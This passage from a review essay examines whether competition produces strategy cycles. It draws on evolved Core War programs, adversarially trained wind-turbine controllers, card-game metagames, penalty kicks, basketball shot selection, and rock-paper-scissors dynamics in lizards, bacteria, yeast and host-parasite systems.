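Loops of three fell by 77 percent as the history grew from one champion to ten. This agrees with the population-size experiment on board games, where larger populations were less likely to get stuck in cycles. The fall is partly built into the method. If every champion beat all its predecessors one-on-one, the champions of a run would rank perfectly by age and there could be no loops. The remaining loops show that some champions still lose to older ones. The count covers only champions from the same run, so it doesn't show whether an outside exploiter would beat them.

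Kumar and colleagues also looked at whether the warriors were becoming more alike. They described a warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human warriors, and its code by an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model produces to summarize a text. They found that:

- behaviour changed less from round to round as a run went on;
- behaviour became more similar across the 96 runs;
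- code stayed as varied across the runs as it had been at the start.

The slowdown within a run is largely a result of the growing list of opponents. The newest champion is half of the opposition in round 2 but only a tenth of it in round 10, so the task changes less with each round.

The convergence across runs is a real finding, since the runs started from different warriors and had no contact with each other. Kumar and colleagues compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. But the convergence is weak, because it appears only when many runs are pooled, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The runs also shared a language model, its instructions and a scoring rule, any of which could have contributed to the convergence. And if most champions came to beat most human warriors, their lists of scores would necessarily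 be similar. Convergence on generalists is relevant to the claim that competition makes agents coherent, but similar battle results are not evidence of consistent preferences.

The lack of convergence in the code is harder to interpret, because an embedding of the raw text also reflects names and comments, which have no effect in battle. Two warriors could work in the same way and still have different embeddings. The embeddings do contain some information about performance, since a linear model based on them accounted for 46 percent of the variation in generality.

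### When both sides keep adapting

The old champions in Digital Red Queen do not adapt. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, let both sides adapt. Their controller steers two simulated wind turbines, one behind the other, so that the front one takes less of the rear one's wind. In a zero-sum game against the controller, an adversary falsifies the sensor readings, within limits such as 10 degrees for wind direction, to reduce the power the turbines produce.

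Quick and colleagues trained controllers against only the newest adversary, against all earlier adversaries plus ordinary sensor noise, or against an adversary that kept learning at the same time. They concluded that probably none of these methods would ever converge. When the controller trained against only the newest adversary, its performance with accurate sensors fell to a low in the fourth round, then recovered after the sixth as it relearned what it had lost. The adversaries also forgot what they had learned, and later ones did less damage to a fixed expert controller than the first one had.

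Training against a longer history of adversaries did not prevent forgetting. Controllers that trained against all earlier adversaries did best with accurate sensors for most of the experiment, but lost that ability after the eighth round. The most robust controller trained against only the newest adversary. In its worst case it produced 7.9 percent more power than turbines with no steering, while a controller trained on ordinary sensor noise produced 39 percent less.

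This seems to contradict the Core War results, but the evidence is weak. Quick and colleagues chose the best controller from each series, so the winner came from a high point in a fluctuating series, not from its end. They also warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, whereas Kumar and colleagues had 96 runs.

The swing also doesn't prove that the contest is nontransitive. A neural network that trains on new opponents can overwrite what it learned about old ones, even if a single controller could handle them all. Core War doesn't have this problem, because each champion is a fixed piece of code that later rounds can copy. To tell forgetting from a true cycle, we would need to know whether any one controller does well against every adversary.

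*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) reports a more explicit cycle from a simulated battle. An attacker sends units down both sides of a board, and four defenders learn to spread out. The attacker then switches to sending a sturdy unit with a dangerous one behind it, and the defenders learn to concentrate their fire. But the paper's curve of rising and falling survival times is an illustration, not a plot of data, and the measured frequencies of the attacker's tactics don't look much like a cycle. After 500 episodes of training, the attacker used the first tactic in 94 percent of episodes and the second in 98 percent, so it had apparently learned to combine them.

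## Card games, video games and sports: shifts in what competitors play

Players of collectible card games also adapt to each other, and tournament records show which decks they chose. In Magic: The Gathering, for example, each player builds a deck before the event, and its chances of winning depend on what everyone else brings. Players call the current mix of decks the metagame, and also use the word for choosing a deck with that mix in mind. If decks beat each other in a loop, players can keep switching among them, but a deck's popularity can also rise and fall because the publisher has changed the cards or somebody has found a better deck.

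### How a metagame moves

Suppose a game has three decks. The aggressive deck is built to win in the first few turns, the control deck to survive until its strong late-game cards can be played, and the combination deck to assemble a few cards that win together. Aggressive beats control, control beats combination, and combination beats aggressive, each 60 percent of the time. Each deck wins half its games against a copy of itself.

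*Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019) defines a deck's win rate against the field as its average over all opponents, weighted by how common they are. If 50 percent of players bring aggressive, 30 percent control and 20 percent combination, the win rates are:

- aggressive: 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 51 percent
- control: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 47 percent
- combination: 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 52 percent

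Combination is the best choice, so players drift towards it. Once half of them play combination and a quarter play each of the others, control wins 52.5 percent of its games, combination 50 percent and aggressive 47.5 percent. Players then move to control, and after that to aggressive, which beats control. As in rock-paper-scissors, each has an equal share at equilibrium.

These advantages are small. A player would need about 2,400 games to tell a 52 percent win rate from 50 percent, so most players must rely on pooled results, which arrive late. By the time they switch, their competitors may have changed strategies too. Groups playing rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory overshot in a similar way.

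### What would count as a cycle

Good evidence for a true cycle would combine:

- a measured matchup table, which gives each deck's win rate against each other deck, with a loop too strong to be luck;
- shares recorded over time, with decks rising in the order that the loop predicts;
- the return of an old deck without new cards or a change of rules.

The last condition is hard to meet. Publishers release new cards every few months and issue balance patches, which strengthen or weaken existing cards. Some rules also depend on popularity. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) describes Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator that sorts creatures into tiers by how often players use them and bars higher-tier creatures from lower tiers. A creature that becomes popular in a higher tier can therefore disappear from a lower one, even if nobody there has found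 a counter to it.

### Hearthstone: shifts that follow the publisher

Zuparic, Khuu and Zach (2020), in *Information theory and player archetype choice in Hearthstone*, followed 166 types of deck in the online card game Hearthstone from December 2016 to December 2019. Their data came from regular reports, with between 2,000 and 5,000 players contributing games each week. They used Shannon entropy, which is highest when all decks are equally common, to measure how evenly players were spread across the available decks.

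Entropy usually jumped just after the publisher changed the cards, because players experimented, then fell as they settled on the strongest decks. Most of the variation came right after these changes, so the publisher seems to have caused many of the biggest shifts. But entropy stays the same when decks merely swap shares, such as when three decks go from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 20, 50 and 30, so players could have been cycling through decks between card changes without affecting it.

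The effects of a publisher's patch can easily be mistaken for adaptation by players. In July 2017 the publisher weakened a card called The Crystal Core, and the deck built on it, Crystal Rogue, dropped out of the metagame. Crystal Rogue had been one of Jade Druid's worst matchups and a very good one for Token Druid. After the patch, Jade Druid became more popular and Token Druid eventually vanished. Token Druid had lost an opponent it did well against, but someone who saw only each deck's share of play might conclude that players had found a counter to it.

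Zuparic and colleagues also estimate that the previous period's shares and win rates explain about 20 percent of the metagame. This figure is weak evidence about how players choose decks. The data did not record which players switched from which deck, so the researchers assumed that players favour decks that were popular or had beaten their own. Assuming a sharper response raises the percentage, whether or not real players respond that way.

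### Pokémon: a loop in the matchup table

The Pokémon card game has a much better matchup table. Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, analysed the 14 most popular decks at tournaments with at least 50 players between 29 January and 19 February 2026. Together these decks made up 69.5 percent of the field. The table contains a clear loop among decks named after their main creatures: Dragapult beat Charizard 64.1 percent of the time, Charizard beat Gardevoir 55.8 percent of the time, and Gardevoir beat Dragapult 62.7 percent of the time. (A tie counts as a third of a win.)

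Some pairings had large samples, such as 2,067 games between Dragapult and a deck called Gholdengo, while others had only around 100. Judging by the decks' shares, Charizard and Gardevoir probably met a little over 200 times, so Charizard's lead in that pairing is unlikely to be luck. However, 14 decks form 364 possible triples, so some weaker loops will arise by chance.

Ramos and Soria print the full results for six leading decks, so we can split the results into a ranking and a cyclic remainder, as in the first section. With ties counted as half a win, the cyclic remainder makes up about 68 percent of the total squared margins. Sampling error probably accounts for less than a tenth of that remainder.

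This figure is high, but it covers only decks that serious players thought worth bringing. Most weak decks had already dropped out, leaving smaller differences in strength for a ranking to capture. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) examined a less selective set, 735 individual creatures from the Pokémon video games. The largest component of their battle results was transitive and closely tied to speed, and the cyclic relations among creature types came second.

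Dragapult was the most popular deck among the Pokémon players, with 15.5 percent of the field, even though its win rate against the 14 decks was only 46.7 percent. Grimmsnarl had a win rate of 52.7 percent but only 5.1 percent of the field. The equilibrium that Ramos and Soria calculated gives Dragapult no share, and this was still true in 78 percent of 10,000 recalculations that allowed for sampling error. Players may keep a losing deck because they know it well or cannot get the cards for another, and this would slow a cycle down.

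There is little evidence that players' choices move round the loop. Ramos and Soria used the replicator equation to predict which decks would gain share, and checked three predictions against trends one day after their data ended. Two were correct. Grimmsnarl was losing share despite having the highest win rate, and they attribute this to the rise of Mega Absol, a deck that beats it. The explanation is plausible, but random guesses would get at least two out of three predictions right half the time.

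### Magic: partial turns

Magic has better records of each deck's share of play over time. Karsten (2026), in *Metagame Mentor*, a column on the game's official site, reports shares and win rates from large tournaments in Standard, a format that allows only fairly recent cards. In early 2026 a deck called Izzet Prowess rose from obscurity to become the format's most popular deck. On 7–8 March Karsten found that it had a good record against Dimir Midrange, which had a good record against Izzet Spellementals, which in turn had a good record against Izzet Prowess. The column does not give win rates for these pairings, so we can't tell how strong the loop is.

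| Tournaments in 2026 | Decks | Prowess share | Prowess win rate | Spellementals share | Midrange share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–22 February | 1,552 | 4.1% | 60.0% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| 7–8 March | 1,913 | 13.9% | 53.5% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| 14–15 March | 974 | 16.1% | 57.4% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 1–3 May (Pro Tour) | about 325 | 30.5% | 49.4% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| Late May | 3,428 | 22.4% | 54.1% | 6.5% | under 1% |

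If the loop drove the metagame, Spellementals should have surged after Prowess, and Midrange after Spellementals. Instead, Spellementals gained only a few points, and Midrange almost disappeared. Prowess was still the most popular deck in late May, and its win rate was above average.

Momo White, another deck favoured against Prowess, had the highest win rate of any named deck on 7–8 March, at 56 percent. The next weekend, Karsten found that its share had grown from 2.5 to 4.3 percent but its win rate had fallen to 48.7 percent, while Prowess was winning more than before.

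Prowess tended to win less when it was more common, as we would expect under negative frequency dependence. It did best when its share was smallest and worst when its share was largest. But there were only five tournaments, and they differed in other ways. The Pro Tour, Magic's top professional event, attracts stronger players, and new cards were released twice. Wizards of the Coast's *Where to Play Magic* gives 6 March as the release date of one set, and Magic.gg's *Pro Tour Secrets of Strixhaven Standard Metagame Breakdown* mentions that another added hundreds of new cards before the May event.

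The best candidate for a return caused by players involves two versions of another deck, Landfall. The older version uses only green cards, and the newer one, Selesnya Landfall, adds some white ones.

| Tournaments in 2026 | Green version | Green-white version |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 May (Pro Tour) | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 16–17 May | 2.8% | 13.8% |
| Late May | 7.1% | 4.4% |

The green-white version won the Pro Tour and had a favourable record against the green one, thanks partly to Erode, a card that removes creatures. Many players then seem to have switched to it. Soon afterwards, Four-Color Control, a deck that generally contains no creatures, became more popular. Erode had few targets against it, and a card from the older green version was more useful. Karsten attributes the green version's return to this shift, and mentions no ban or new set in those weeks. In late May, the green version won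 55.9 percent of its matches and the green-white version won 48.2 percent.

This looks like part of a cycle, in which players abandoned a deck and took it up again within a month because their opponents had changed, but it is only one episode. The green version recovered less than half of its earlier share, the tournaments had different players, and Karsten does not report how either version did against Four-Color Control. The two versions also share most of their cards, so switching back was easy.

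### Counters and discoveries

A new deck that does well may be a counter to whatever is popular, or it may simply be better than people expected. Comparing its results against the popular decks with its results against everyone else helps to tell these apart. At the Pro Tour in early 2026, decks built around a card called Badgermole Cub made up 44.8 percent of the field. Karsten reports that they won only about 40 percent of their matches against other decks, and gives separate results for several of the newcomers:

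| New deck | Players | Win rate against Cub decks | Win rate against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temur Harmonizer | 5 | 82% | 53% |
| Izzet Spellementals | 15 | 80% | 63% |
| Dimir Excruciator | 7 | 57% | 59% |

Temur Harmonizer was mainly a counter, so we would expect it to fade once players stopped playing the Cub decks. Dimir Excruciator, which won the tournament, did about equally well against everyone and looks more like a discovery. Spellementals was partly a counter and partly a discovery. But the numbers are small, and professional teams designed these decks, so part of their success may be due to the players.

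*Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) suggests that designers can start a new deck as an exploiter of the most dominant one, since it will then beat at least one deck that many people play. The designers at the Pro Tour did not need to wait for the Cub decks to win there, because they could guess what others would bring. When players think ahead like this, a deck can meet its counter on the day it becomes popular, and published deck shares may miss a step of the cycle.

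Similarly, two players at the May Pro Tour expected to face many Prowess decks, so they moved cards that are good against Prowess into their main deck from their sideboard, a reserve for later games in a match. They won 14 of their 18 matches, the best win rate of any deck at the event, according to Karsten.

### Penalty kicks: mixing that seems to last

Sports have fewer rule changes to confuse the picture. In football, a goalkeeper facing a penalty has to choose a side at about the same moment as the kicker. Suppose a kick to the kicker's stronger side scores 70 percent of the time if the goalkeeper dives that way, a kick to the weaker side scores 60 percent if the goalkeeper guesses right, and any other kick scores 90 percent. At equilibrium, both players choose the stronger side 60 percent of the time. The kicker then scores 78 percent of the time from either side:

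- stronger side: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 78 percent
- weaker side: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent

At equilibrium, then, each player should do equally well with either choice, and nobody should be able to predict a player's next choice from the earlier ones. In 2003 the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tested both predictions on 1,417 professional penalty kicks from 1995 to 2000, and the results agreed with equilibrium play.

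*Game Plan* (2020) repeated some of this work with 12,399 kicks taken from 2011 to 2017 in leagues in Europe, the Americas and Asia. For one of the choices, the equilibrium frequency was 40.8 percent and the observed frequency was 38.5 percent. For the older kicks, the figures were 43.2 and 40.0 percent. The equilibrium frequencies are estimated from scoring rates, so gaps of two or three points are not clear evidence against equilibrium.

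The average over thousands of kicks does not show that individual players mix well. If six kickers in ten always shot to their stronger side and the others never did, the average could match the equilibrium even though every kicker was predictable. *Stop Guessing* (2025) notes that when researchers grouped players by style, the recommended mix differed from group to group. Averages can also match the equilibrium while play cycles around it, as in rock-paper-scissors. The test of whether choices depend on earlier ones is therefore the more important evidence that kickers and goalkeepers are not cycling through strategies in response to each other.

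### Three-pointers: a tactic that spread and stayed

In basketball, a shot from outside a marked line is worth three points and a closer one is worth two. A three-pointer that goes in 36 percent of the time averages 1.08 points, and a two-pointer has to go in 54 percent of the time to match it. *The Anatomy of the Three-Point Shot* (2016) has figures for three-point attempts going back to the 1980–81 season, so teams could use the shot for decades before it became dominant.

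*Expected Points Above Average* (2024) counts shots by court region in NBA basketball. Starting in the 2012/13 season, teams took more three-pointers and fewer mid-range shots (those from inside the three-point line but not close to the basket). *How do the professional players select their shot locations?* (2025) attributes the shift to statistical analysis showing that three-pointers were among the most efficient shots.

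The rise of three-pointers looks like a discovery that spread through the league, not one step in a cycle. In a cycle, defenders would have countered the three-pointer and teams would have gone back to mid-range shots, which has not happened on any large scale. Shooting percentages from the different regions of the court stayed fairly steady as the number of three-pointers grew. The change improved how teams attack, but early adopters gained only a temporary lead because rivals could copy them.

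Taking the tactic further may gain teams little. *Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes* (2026) finds that NBA teams are already very close to the mix of shots with the best trade-off between expected points and risk. In its model, the best mix has slightly fewer three-pointers and mid-range shots and more shots at the basket, though the balance differs for each team.

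## Lizards, bacteria and yeast: cycles among competing types

New cards and rule changes make it hard to tell whether card players are cycling through the same strategies. Cycles are easier to test for in microbes, because biologists can grow any two strains together, count the survivors, and freeze samples to compete against later generations. The best-known biological cycle, however, comes from wild lizards, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

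### Three kinds of male lizard

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males have no territory, look like females, and sneak onto other males' territories to mate. Orange males take females from blue males, yellow males sneak past orange males, and blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out.

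The biologists Sinervo and Lively reported this loop in 1996, in a paper reproduced in part by Hilbe (2025), in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*. They mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 males a year on a sandstone outcrop and counted the females on each. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. They also estimated how a male's neighbours affected his access to females:

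| Link in the loop | Effect of each extra neighbour |
|---|---|
| Orange over blue | A blue male lost 0.11 females per orange neighbour |
| Yellow over orange | An orange male lost a share of 0.55 females per yellow neighbour |
| Blue over yellow | A blue male gained a share of 0.25 females per yellow neighbour |

These effects come from different years, and the counts cover only one cycle. If the colours had followed one another in random order, that order would have matched the loop half the time.

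Friedman, Magnani and colleagues ran a better test in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (2017). They used counts from the original outcrop for 1990 to 2013, and from three other sites that researchers had stocked in 1999, each with an excess of a different colour. They fitted the replicator equation to the yearly changes and confirmed that the best responses form a loop: yellow does best against orange, blue against yellow, and orange against blue.

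However, they also found that each colour does worst when it is common. In a mostly orange population, blue males would also spread, but more slowly than yellow ones. Earlier estimates, based only on how many offspring males sired, had blue males doing worse than orange ones in such a population. With the new payoffs and constant conditions, the population would spiral inwards within about eight years and settle at roughly 38 percent orange, 40 percent blue and 22 percent yellow.

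Friedman and colleagues think the cycle continues because summer heat and crowding change the payoffs every year, so the equilibrium keeps shifting as the lizard population moves toward it. This would also explain why the four sites, which started out of step, were cycling roughly together within ten generations. The weather seems to change the lizards' payoffs much as the publisher's patches do in Hearthstone.

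### Two inherited types, not three

Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, showed that yellow males have no gene variant of their own. The earlier work had all assumed that three variants of one gene produce the three colours. Corl and colleagues compared the DNA of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found a single region that separates them. All the orange males had two copies of an "orange" variant, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of a "blue" variant. They estimate that about 91 percent of yellow males carry a blue copy.

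One hypothesis is that a male lizard with a blue copy of the gene turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. This fits earlier observations that some yellow males turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory becomes free. It also fits 14 years of field counts, in which blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years and orange males in the others.

If a strategy is an inherited way of competing, these lizards have only two, which is too few to form a loop. One is to be orange, and the other is to guard mates with a territory and sneak without one. The three behaviours do form a loop, but only two genetic variants persist, in balance with each other. The counts also look more like a swing between orange and the other two colours than a steady rotation through all three.

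The two-variant model can still produce cycles. In one version they last six generations, close to the roughly five years that biologists see in the field, while cycles in the three-variant model last 44 generations. The two-variant model is also more stable. In simulated populations of 100, the three-variant model lost a variant within 1,000 generations in 91 percent of trials, compared with only 3 percent for the two-variant model when 40 percent of the males with a blue copy became yellow. Real populations have lost at least one colour eight times across the species' range, but elsewhere the full set has lasted for millions of years.

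Another species with similar colour types does not necessarily play a similar game. UC Santa Cruz has reported the same three-way contest in a second lizard species, with white-bellied males in the guarding role. But *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* reports no evidence that the colour types of the European common wall lizard differ in these ways. Corl and colleagues describe known examples outside side-blotched lizards as rare.

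### Why a surface preserves the loop

The bacterium *E. coli* is a clearer case, because all three types are inherited. Some strains carry genes for a colicin, a toxin that kills related bacteria, and for immunity to it. Other strains are sensitive to the toxin, and some of these acquire mutations that make them resistant.

- The producer kills the sensitive strain.
- The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because the mutations that block the toxin also tend to hinder the uptake of nutrients.
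- The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because it doesn't bear the cost of carrying the toxin genes.

In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested whether a colicin-producing strain, a sensitive strain and a resistant strain could live together. They first measured the strains' growth in pairs. For every ten times the sensitive strain doubled, the resistant strain doubled about six times in liquid and seven on a plate. For every ten times the producer doubled, the resistant strain doubled about 19 times. They didn't quantify the producer's advantage over the sensitive strain, but a spot of colicin left a large clear patch in a layer of sensitive cells.

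They then grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, moving a sample to fresh food each day. In one treatment the bacteria grew in a shaken flask. In another they grew on plates, and the researchers transferred them by pressing each plate and then a fresh one onto the same piece of velvet, which preserved the pattern of patches. All three strains remained common on these plates. In the flask, the sensitive strain and the producer fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain.

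The outcomes differ because the strains mix in a flask but meet only where their patches touch on a plate. In the flask, the toxin reaches all the sensitive cells and wipes them out. With no sensitive cells left to outgrow it, the resistant strain displaces the producer. On the plate, producers advance into sensitive patches, sensitive cells into resistant patches, and resistant cells into producer patches, so a strain that gains ground on one side loses it on another.

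A third treatment ruled out a simpler explanation, that bacteria just behave differently on a solid surface. The researchers again used plates, but at each transfer they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the patches. The result was much the same as in the flask. In a computer simulation, the strains could also coexist for long periods when cells interacted only with their neighbours, but not when they interacted with the whole population.

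Movement can have the same effect as stirring. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) point out that earlier models mostly kept individuals in one place, whereas animals migrate and bacteria swim. In their model, the types can coexist when movement is limited, but too much movement mixes the population and destroys the patches.

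### Survival of the weakest

The 2002 experiment ended after one week because resistant mutants were appearing among the sensitive cells. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) ran a similar contest for up to 30 days. They engineered three strains of *E. coli*, labelled red, green and blue. Each strain made a different toxin and was immune to its own and one rival's. Red killed green, green killed blue, and blue killed red.

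The three strains grew at similar rates, but their toxins differed in strength. On plates with only two strains, red eliminated green in under five days, green eliminated blue in six, and blue eliminated red in seven. When all three grew together, the weakest killer, blue, took over the plate at four of the five starting densities. At the fifth, all three strains survived for the full 30 days.

Blue might have won because it could kill red, the strongest strain, or because it was itself the weakest. To test which explanation was right, Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes so that the loop ran the other way. Red now killed blue, blue killed green, and green killed red. Blue won again, even though green was now the strain that could kill red.

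Blue won because it was slow to kill its victim. In the first loop, red survived blue's attacks long enough to wipe out green, the only strain that could kill blue. Blue then wiped out red. In the reversed loop, green survived blue's attacks long enough to wipe out red, which was the strain that could kill blue in that loop.

The Nash equilibrium would have been a poor way to predict the winner. Suppose red, green and blue have killing strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and we use these as margins in a payoff matrix. In the first loop, the equilibrium is half blue, a third red and a sixth green. In the reversed loop, it is half green, a third blue and a sixth red, so we would expect green to win. The equilibrium describes a mix in which all three strains are present, but on the plates a strain that died out could not return.

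Liao and colleagues ran each density only once, so their results depend heavily on simulations. In the simulations, the weakest strain didn't always win. When the middle strain was almost as weak as the weakest, the middle strain usually won, and for some strengths in between, all three could survive. The strongest strain never won from an evenly spaced start, but it could win if it began in the centre of concentric rings, where the middle strain shielded it from the weakest. Starting each strain in its own cluster made coexistence more likely.

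Local interaction therefore helps sustain a loop, but may not be enough when the links differ in strength. Liao and colleagues also suggest that such loops could stop bacteria from evolving ever deadlier toxins, because the deadliest strain tends to destroy the rival that was keeping its own enemy in check.

### A yeast that lost to its ancestor

The strains in these contests were meant to stay the same while their shares changed, but in a yeast experiment the loop evolved between a strain and its own descendants. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations in a sugary broth, with samples frozen along the way. When they noticed that a clone from the end of one population's run lost to the ancestor, they thawed a clone from generation 335 and tested all three pairs.

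| Competition | Advantage of the later clone |
|---|---|
| Generation 335 against the ancestor | 3.8% |
| Generation 1,000 against generation 335 | 1.2% |
| Generation 1,000 against the ancestor | Often negative, depending on starting shares |
| Generation 1,000 against the ancestor without its virus | 4.3% |

The clone from generation 1,000 often lost to the ancestor, although it would have won by about 5 percent if the first two margins added up. It lost because of a "killer" virus that lives inside yeast cells and passes only from a cell to its offspring. The virus carries a gene for a toxin and for immunity to it. The ancestor made the toxin and was immune. The clone from generation 335 no longer made the toxin but was still immune. The clone from generation 1,000 had lost both abilities, so the ancestor could poison it.

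To check this, Buskirk and colleagues cured the ancestor of its virus and repeated the competition. The late clone now won by 4.3 percent whatever the starting shares, which is close to the sum of the two steps. They also gave the cured ancestor the virus from generation 335. Its fitness did not differ significantly from the original ancestor's, so the clone's 3.8 percent gain came from mutations in the yeast's own genes.

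The yeast stopped making the toxin because of selection among the viruses inside its cells. Each cell contains around a hundred virus particles, and mutant viruses outcompeted the original. When Buskirk and colleagues put a mutant and the original together in the same cells, every line lost the ability to kill. They also found that making the toxin did not measurably reduce the yeast's fitness, so saving energy does not seem to explain the loss. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, explain that a toxin gives no advantage when all competitors are immune. Once the toxin was gone from the population, there was no selection for immunity to it.

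The three clones form a full loop, but only when the late clone starts below a certain share of the population. Ancestral cells release more toxin when there are more of them, so a few ancestors among many late cells would lose. Because of this positive frequency dependence, the loop probably wouldn't make the population cycle. Someone would have to reintroduce the ancestor in large numbers to start the next turn, whereas a single newcomer can do so in rock-paper-scissors.

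### Local improvement and overall improvement

Each successful yeast clone only had to outcompete the cells living alongside it. By generation 335 those cells no longer made the toxin, so a later mutant could lose its immunity without being at a disadvantage. The last clone could therefore lose to the first, even though each clone in the sequence had outcompeted the one before it.

The same thing can happen to a program that trains only against its latest version. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues kept old champions in the battles, so a new program that lost its defence against one of them would usually score worse. The yeast did not compete against its old opponents as it evolved, because they were kept frozen.

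The evolved yeast was still clearly better than an ancestor without the virus. It gained general ability but lost one specific defence, so whether it improved "overall" depends on whether its opponents include toxin producers. The same problem arises with a program that gets stronger at ordinary Go but can still be beaten by one exploiter.

Buskirk and colleagues also checked how often the virus decays. Of 142 populations with the same ancestor, about half had a weaker toxin or none by generation 1,000, and about 10 percent had lost both the toxin and immunity. None clearly regained either ability, and none lost immunity while keeping the toxin. However, the 142 populations are not independent cases, because of the 57 whose altered viruses the researchers sequenced, 42 had one of three mutations that were probably already present in the shared starting culture. Losing both abilities only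 creates the conditions for a loop, and they demonstrated the full loop in just one population.

Buskirk and colleagues argue that their yeast experiment provides the only known case of nontransitivity in a direct line of descent. A well-known 1983 report claimed an earlier case, also in yeast, with four complete takeovers by new mutants in 245 generations. Buskirk and colleagues calculate that even the strongest known mutation in those conditions would need at least 150 generations for a single takeover. They think the earlier researchers had compared relatives living at the same time rather than ancestors and descendants.

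### How common are loops?

*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues, 2025) tested *E. coli* strains that carried one or two of five helpful mutations from a long-running evolution experiment. The strains competed in pairs, starting at shares of about 1, 20, 80 and 99 percent. In about 80 percent of pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and it usually shrank as the strain spread. This result does not by itself show that nontransitive competition is widespread.

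But they use "non-transitivity" for any departure from additivity, which would include even the "ladder", where the margins don't add up but the order is clear. The departures they found were typically within about 20 percent per cycle, or 3 percent per generation, and they don't report a full loop in the main text.

Much of the effect arises because a fast-growing strain uses up the food sooner when it is in the majority, which leaves less time for its advantage to build up. For example, an advantage of 0.1 per hour adds up to 0.8 if the food lasts eight hours but only 0.7 if it lasts seven. The faster strain still always wins, so this mechanism alone cannot produce a loop. In at least two pairs, each strain gained when it was rare, which must have another cause. Even then, the two strains can coexist without a third strain to complete a loop.

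Other results look more like a ranking than a cycle. In *Competition dynamics in long‐term propagations of Schizosaccharomyces pombe strain communities* (2021), Durão, Amicone and colleagues grew as many as five strains of fission yeast together for about 370 generations. They had first tested one strain, marked with a fluorescent protein, against each of the others. It lost to three and beat one. As those results suggested, it usually died out in the larger groups, in 52 of 55 cases. But they didn't test the other strains against each other, so they could have missed a cycle.

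In 9 of the 11 kinds of community that began with three or more strains, the final community did worse against the original marked strain than the starting one had. This is a little like the yeast that lost to its ancestor, but the two measurements covered different lengths of time, and there was no sign of a toxin.

| Competitors | Full loop? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Side-blotched lizards | Among behaviours | Best responses form a loop, but there are only two inherited types |
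| *E. coli*, 2002 | Yes | Growth measured for two links, killing observed for the third |
| Engineered *E. coli* | Yes, by design | All three pairs tested |
| Yeast and its ancestor | Yes, at some starting shares | All three pairs tested |
| *E. coli* mutants, 2025 | None reported | Margins don't add up |
| Fission yeast | Unknown | Results fit a ranking, but some pairs untested |

We can't infer from these experiments how often loops occur in nature, because researchers chose or built several of the systems to study loops. Surveys of wild species give mixed results. Greig and Ono call circular interactions common and cite a 2018 survey of five major groups of organisms. Liao and colleagues cite a 2015 paper that found circular competition widespread in plant communities, and a 2017 paper that found it infrequent among annual plants.

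The disagreement may arise partly because all three microbial loops involve a toxin and a specific defence against it, while the strains in the other two experiments seem mainly to have competed for food. Fast growth is an advantage over almost any rival, whereas immunity helps only against one that makes the matching toxin. Loops might therefore be more common where competitors attack each other directly, though competition for resources can produce them too.

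## Hosts and parasites: continual adaptation on two sides

When a parasite spreads, its hosts tend to evolve resistance, and the parasite then tends to evolve ways around it. Hosts and parasites keep producing new types, whereas the *E. coli* strains that shared a plate in 2002 had roughly the same abilities at the end of the week as at the start. Biologists often call this continual adaptation red-queen dynamics, although Leigh Van Valen first used the name for a hypothesis about extinction.

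### Van Valen's hypothesis

In 1973, Van Valen reported from the fossil record that the probability of extinction within a group of related organisms stays essentially constant over time, as Solé explains in *Revisiting Van Valen's Red Queen Hypothesis*. A lineage that has survived for a long time is therefore no safer than a new one, even though we might expect it to be better adapted. If a group loses 10 percent of its species every million years, 59 percent last for five million years and 35 percent for ten million, and these survivors still face a 10 percent risk over the next million.

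Van Valen explained the fossil pattern by proposing that species evolve against each other. When one species improves, life gets harder for its competitors, predators or prey. They evolve too, so no species gains a lasting advantage and the risk of extinction never falls. The pattern alone doesn't establish this, because droughts or eruptions that struck old and young species alike would also make the risk independent of age.

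Biologists now use the name "Red Queen" both for the cycles of hosts and parasites and for the idea that such cycles explain why so many organisms reproduce sexually. Van Valen's paper did not discuss sex, and both later uses concern changes within species over generations, while his account of extinction concerns millions of years. Evidence for cycles in a pond is therefore not evidence for his account.

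### Two genetic models

In the matching-allele model, a parasite can infect only hosts whose type fits its own. With two types on each side, parasite 1 infects only host 1, and parasite 2 infects only host 2. Suppose most hosts are type 1:

1. Parasite 1 can infect most hosts, so it spreads.
2. Host 2 escapes parasite 1 and becomes common.
3. Parasite 2 now has plenty of hosts and replaces parasite 1.
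4. Host 1 escapes parasite 2 and becomes common again.

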